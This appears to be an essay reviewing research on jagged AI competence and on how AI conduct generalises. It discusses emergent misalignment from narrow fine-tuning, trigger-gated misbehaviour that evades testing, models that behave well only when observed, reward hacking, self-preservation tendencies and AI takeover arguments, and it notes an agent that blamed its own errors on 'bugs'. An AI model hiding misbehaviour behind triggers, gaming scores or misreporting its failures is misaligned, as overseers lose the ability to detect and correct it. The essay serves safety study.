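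Mineault and colleagues trace jaggedness to AI systems' lack of human abilities such as noticing that a plan is failing. They conclude that people's intuitions about how an AI's behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

They care about the type of failure as well as the number. Their chess program with working graphics but illegal positions is strange because a novice programmer might struggle with the graphics but would at least check that the program did its job. They think systems with such unpredictable failures will fit badly into human groups. They want AI systems to fail in ways that people can detect and interpret.

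Competent adults have uneven abilities too, but they can often make up for a weakness because they notice it, like a student who puts off work, gets a D and then studies twice as hard. Toner gives an example of an AI that did not notice its weakness. In AI Village, an online project that sets AI agents a goal, Google's Gemini tried to sell merchandise and then wrote a blog post about its technical problems, including a publish button that did not respond. Nearly all of these "bugs" were Gemini's own failures to click in the right place. A person who knew they were this clumsy could ask a colleague to do the clicking.

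The general factor in models' benchmark scores doesn't answer Mineault and colleagues' argument, because it ranks models rather than tasks. A better objection is that human mental processes may be only one of several things that can make failures predictable.

### The calculator argument

Anthis and colleagues write that people rely on calculators "without hesitation", although calculators are not humanlike. They conclude that a tool doesn't have to be humanlike for its users to know where it will fail. They leave open whether people would still prefer a humanlike system even if it were no more predictable.

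An AI's differences from people can be an advantage. Anthis and colleagues note that if a person and an AI know exactly the same facts, the two together may do no better on a test of knowledge than either would alone.

The insurance example supports their main point. Suppose the AI's 50 errors all fall among 100 claims with handwritten dates, which people read easily. The AI's order of difficulty is nothing like the human one, but a supervisor who knows about it can check those 100 claims and find every error, as she did with the clerk. She knew the clerk's pattern of errors before he started, because she finds the same claims hard herself, whereas somebody has to discover the AI's pattern.

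This is easy with a calculator for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot:

- The calculator's keys show which tasks it accepts, while a chatbot accepts any request.
- One procedure covers every multiplication, so a few correct products are good evidence about the rest. A chatbot can answer a question correctly and then fail on the same question in other words.
- A calculator shows an error message when a number is too large for it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks like a right one.
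- The next calculator will multiply in the same way, but the next version of a model may fail on different tasks.

Calculators show that a tool can be predictable enough to trust without being humanlike, but they don't show that a general-purpose chatbot can. Chatbots, unlike calculators, also encourage users to mistakenly expect them to find the same tasks easy or hard as a person would. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that conversation makes people more likely to see a system as humanlike, which may lead them to expect this.

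Mineault and colleagues would presumably accept the calculator example but reply that nobody can list what a chatbot does in the same way. The disagreement is partly about whether users, or organisations that test models for them, can learn a model's pattern of errors faster than new versions change it. The programs that forecast a model's success from a task's demands are some evidence that they can, though the forecasts are still rough.

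### Uneven people and the institutions around them

People's skills are uneven too, and institutions have long coped with it. A hospital has an anaesthetist give the anaesthetic, however brilliant the heart surgeon is, and it requires licences and arranges second opinions. On this view, an AI is another colleague with uneven skills, and organisations need to build similar arrangements around it.

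Toner comes close to this position. She expects AI to remain jagged for some time, partly because much of what a job requires never reaches the model. For example, one of her colleagues manages research grants, and has to use awkward websites, work from partly outdated guidance and know whom to ask for an exception. Toner thinks pairing people with AI may therefore stay useful for a long time, with people making up for the AI's weaknesses, and that designers should pay more attention to trust between the two. She expects a turbulent transition that favours organisations that can change how they work.

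Pairing a person with an AI can work better than pairing two people, because the AI's jagged competence makes their errors overlap less. Suppose two workers process every insurance claim separately and a supervisor looks into each disagreement. Two clerks who each fail 50 of the same 100 hard claims will both be wrong on about 25, if their errors within those 100 are independent. A clerk and the AI will both be wrong on 2 or 3, because the AI fails only about one in 20 of the claims that the clerk gets wrong. Two copies of the same model would be a poor pair, since they probably fail on many of the same claims.

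This arrangement takes twice the work, and the clerk must reach his answer without seeing the AI's. The BCG consultants, by contrast, could see GPT-4's recommendation as they worked.

Existing checks may also target the wrong errors. Many organisations send difficult cases to a senior colleague and let routine ones through without review, which would catch about 5 of the AI's 50 errors. Institutions also rely on people having a reputation to protect or a licence to lose, which an AI lacks. The comparison with people whose skills are uneven is therefore a good reason to think that organisations can cope with jagged AI, but not that their present checks are enough.

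### From skill to conduct

An employer needs a bookkeeper to be honest as well as good with figures. People tend to treat honesty as a general trait, so a candidate who lies about one job on her CV may lose the offer even if that job had nothing to do with bookkeeping. Users of AI face a similar question about whether a model's conduct in some situations predicts its conduct in others, because developers can test only a small share of the situations in which it will be used.

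Conduct is in one way harder to test than skill, because someone who notices an observer can behave well for an hour, but nobody can solve an equation by pretending to know how. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same worry about AI, that a deceptive model might detect the change from training to ordinary use and behave well only when observed. The paper adds that models can also go wrong in new settings without any deceit.

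The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. As Hunter and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security holes could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. When a model was trained to write insecure code only after a trigger, it misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

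Later studies found the effect in other settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on incorrect answers in many fields, during reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice, then tried to repair the damage by adjusting the model's internal numbers towards a pattern associated with honesty. The table gives ranges because they did this in two ways.

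| | Original model | After the financial training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 20.8–24.2% |
| Score on a test of honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 74.6–79.4% |

Training on one kind of bad advice therefore damaged the model's conduct in general and, to a smaller extent, its honesty. The repair made the model more honest than it had been originally, but more than a fifth of its answers remained misaligned. Good conduct and honesty seem to be linked but distinct traits.

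*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a common explanation for the link. An LLM learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and later training brings out one of them, a helpful assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training the model on it moves the model towards the malicious one. If this is right, the model's traits occur together partly because they occur together in the characters people write about.

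*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a version of this explanation. The study identified a set of directions in one model's internal numbers that existed before any harmful training. With these directions removed throughout fine-tuning, 0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is fairly strong evidence that the directions cause the effect in that model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the method doesn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one.

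The effect also varies considerably. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "broad (yet uneven)" across test questions, although the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports an average effect of only 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

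If a model deliberately slips security holes into code, emergent misalignment gives users reason to trust its advice on other subjects less, much as they would a person's. It gives them less reason to infer good conduct everywhere from good conduct in one setting, because the experiments mostly show how the effects of harmful training spread.

### Do good traits go together as they do in people?

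Comparisons between models give more direct evidence about good conduct. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well had drawbacks or was awkward. In one, a user cites experience with a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. An LLM judge scored the models on 37 kinds of behaviour. About 95% of the correlations between these scores were positive, and one factor explained 60.2% of the variance, nearly as much as Ilić and Gignac found for models' skills.

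A model that behaves better than its rivals in one respect usually does so in others. This is partly because more capable models behaved better. Petrova and Burden estimate that capability accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor that summarises this pattern. They also warn that 24 models is a small sample for studying 37 behaviours, and that the pattern, like the one in benchmark scores, could arise because developers work on everything at once.

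Self-preservation, which includes how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown, was almost unrelated to the general factor (a correlation of about −0.1). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best models, scored 4.88 out of 5 on safety but 4.03 on resisting deliberate manipulation, which was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models. Good conduct with ordinary users therefore does not reliably predict good conduct with an attacker.

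Even two tests of the same trait may give different results. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares several models on 33 tests of conduct. Two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks the information to answer were strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) were not. A developer who ran only one of the reward hacking tests could easily misjudge how a model would do on the other.

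Hunter and colleagues tested whether traits go together in models as they do in people. They trained three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how 23 other traits changed. The untrained traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the trained one. Predictions based on correlations between traits in human psychology correlated 0.32 with the actual shifts, while predictions based on how the same training had changed the other models correlated 0.71. If the shifts follow bell curves, the predictions from human psychology correctly identify the larger of two shifts about 61% of the time, and those from the other models about 76%.

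Some of the errors would matter to anyone relying on human intuition. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. Training a model to claim that it was sentient made it more inclined to preserve itself.

Much of the change also had little to do with the trained trait. A model's average shift under all the other kinds of training predicted its shift under a given kind fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. Some of the apparent links between traits may therefore arise because fine-tuning in general wears away the assistant's character. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and relied mainly on one LLM as judge, so the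 results for individual pairs of traits are less certain than the overall pattern. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, whereas an employer would be unlikely to recheck a bookkeeper's honesty after a two-day course.

### How humanlike do safe motives need to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. His argument resembles the calculator argument, but it concerns conduct rather than skill. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over the world and remake it into something worthless to people.

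Carlsmith compares an AI that must choose only permitted actions to a program that must recognise cats. Image-recognition programs make some mistakes that no person would, but they identify new photographs well enough to be useful. He thinks small differences from human concepts matter much more if an AI pursues a value as far as it can, as in his example of creating the most catlike image possible. An AI that follows instructions has the easier task of recognising actions it should reject.

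He also imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The difference does harm only if the AI meets a situation where it matters. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases. Someone can trust Sally in an unusual situation without assuming that Bob would lie in it.

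The comparison with Bob and Sally is weaker than it looks. Both are human and probably learned about honesty in similar ways, which is good reason to think their concepts differ only a little. But nobody knows how far schmonesty differs from honesty, and the results for cooperation show that a trait with a familiar name can come with other traits we don't expect. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make an AI's conduct harder to predict. He claims only that "different from us in some cases" doesn't imply "catastrophic in the cases that matter", which seems right.

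He also objects that people who cite alarming incidents as evidence that AI conduct is hard to control often don't count the absence of more such incidents as evidence to the contrary. The objection is fair, and a user who has seen a model follow instructions many times has some evidence that it will do so again. But most of that evidence comes from situations where the AI had no chance to do serious harm. Carlsmith considers the step from those situations to dangerous ones a central difficulty, and says that reliability standards should be "radically higher" for an AI that might destroy the world than for one that sorts images. Matching a competent person's error rate would fall far short of the standard such an AI should meet.

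He proposes training an AI on one range of choices and testing it on others to learn how its conduct carries over. Researchers could do this today with harmless choices, such as training a model to respect spending limits and then testing whether it respects limits on access to private files. The results would show how quickly conduct deteriorates as situations become less familiar. They would be weaker evidence about situations where the AI could gain real power by misbehaving, since researchers can't safely give it that opportunity.
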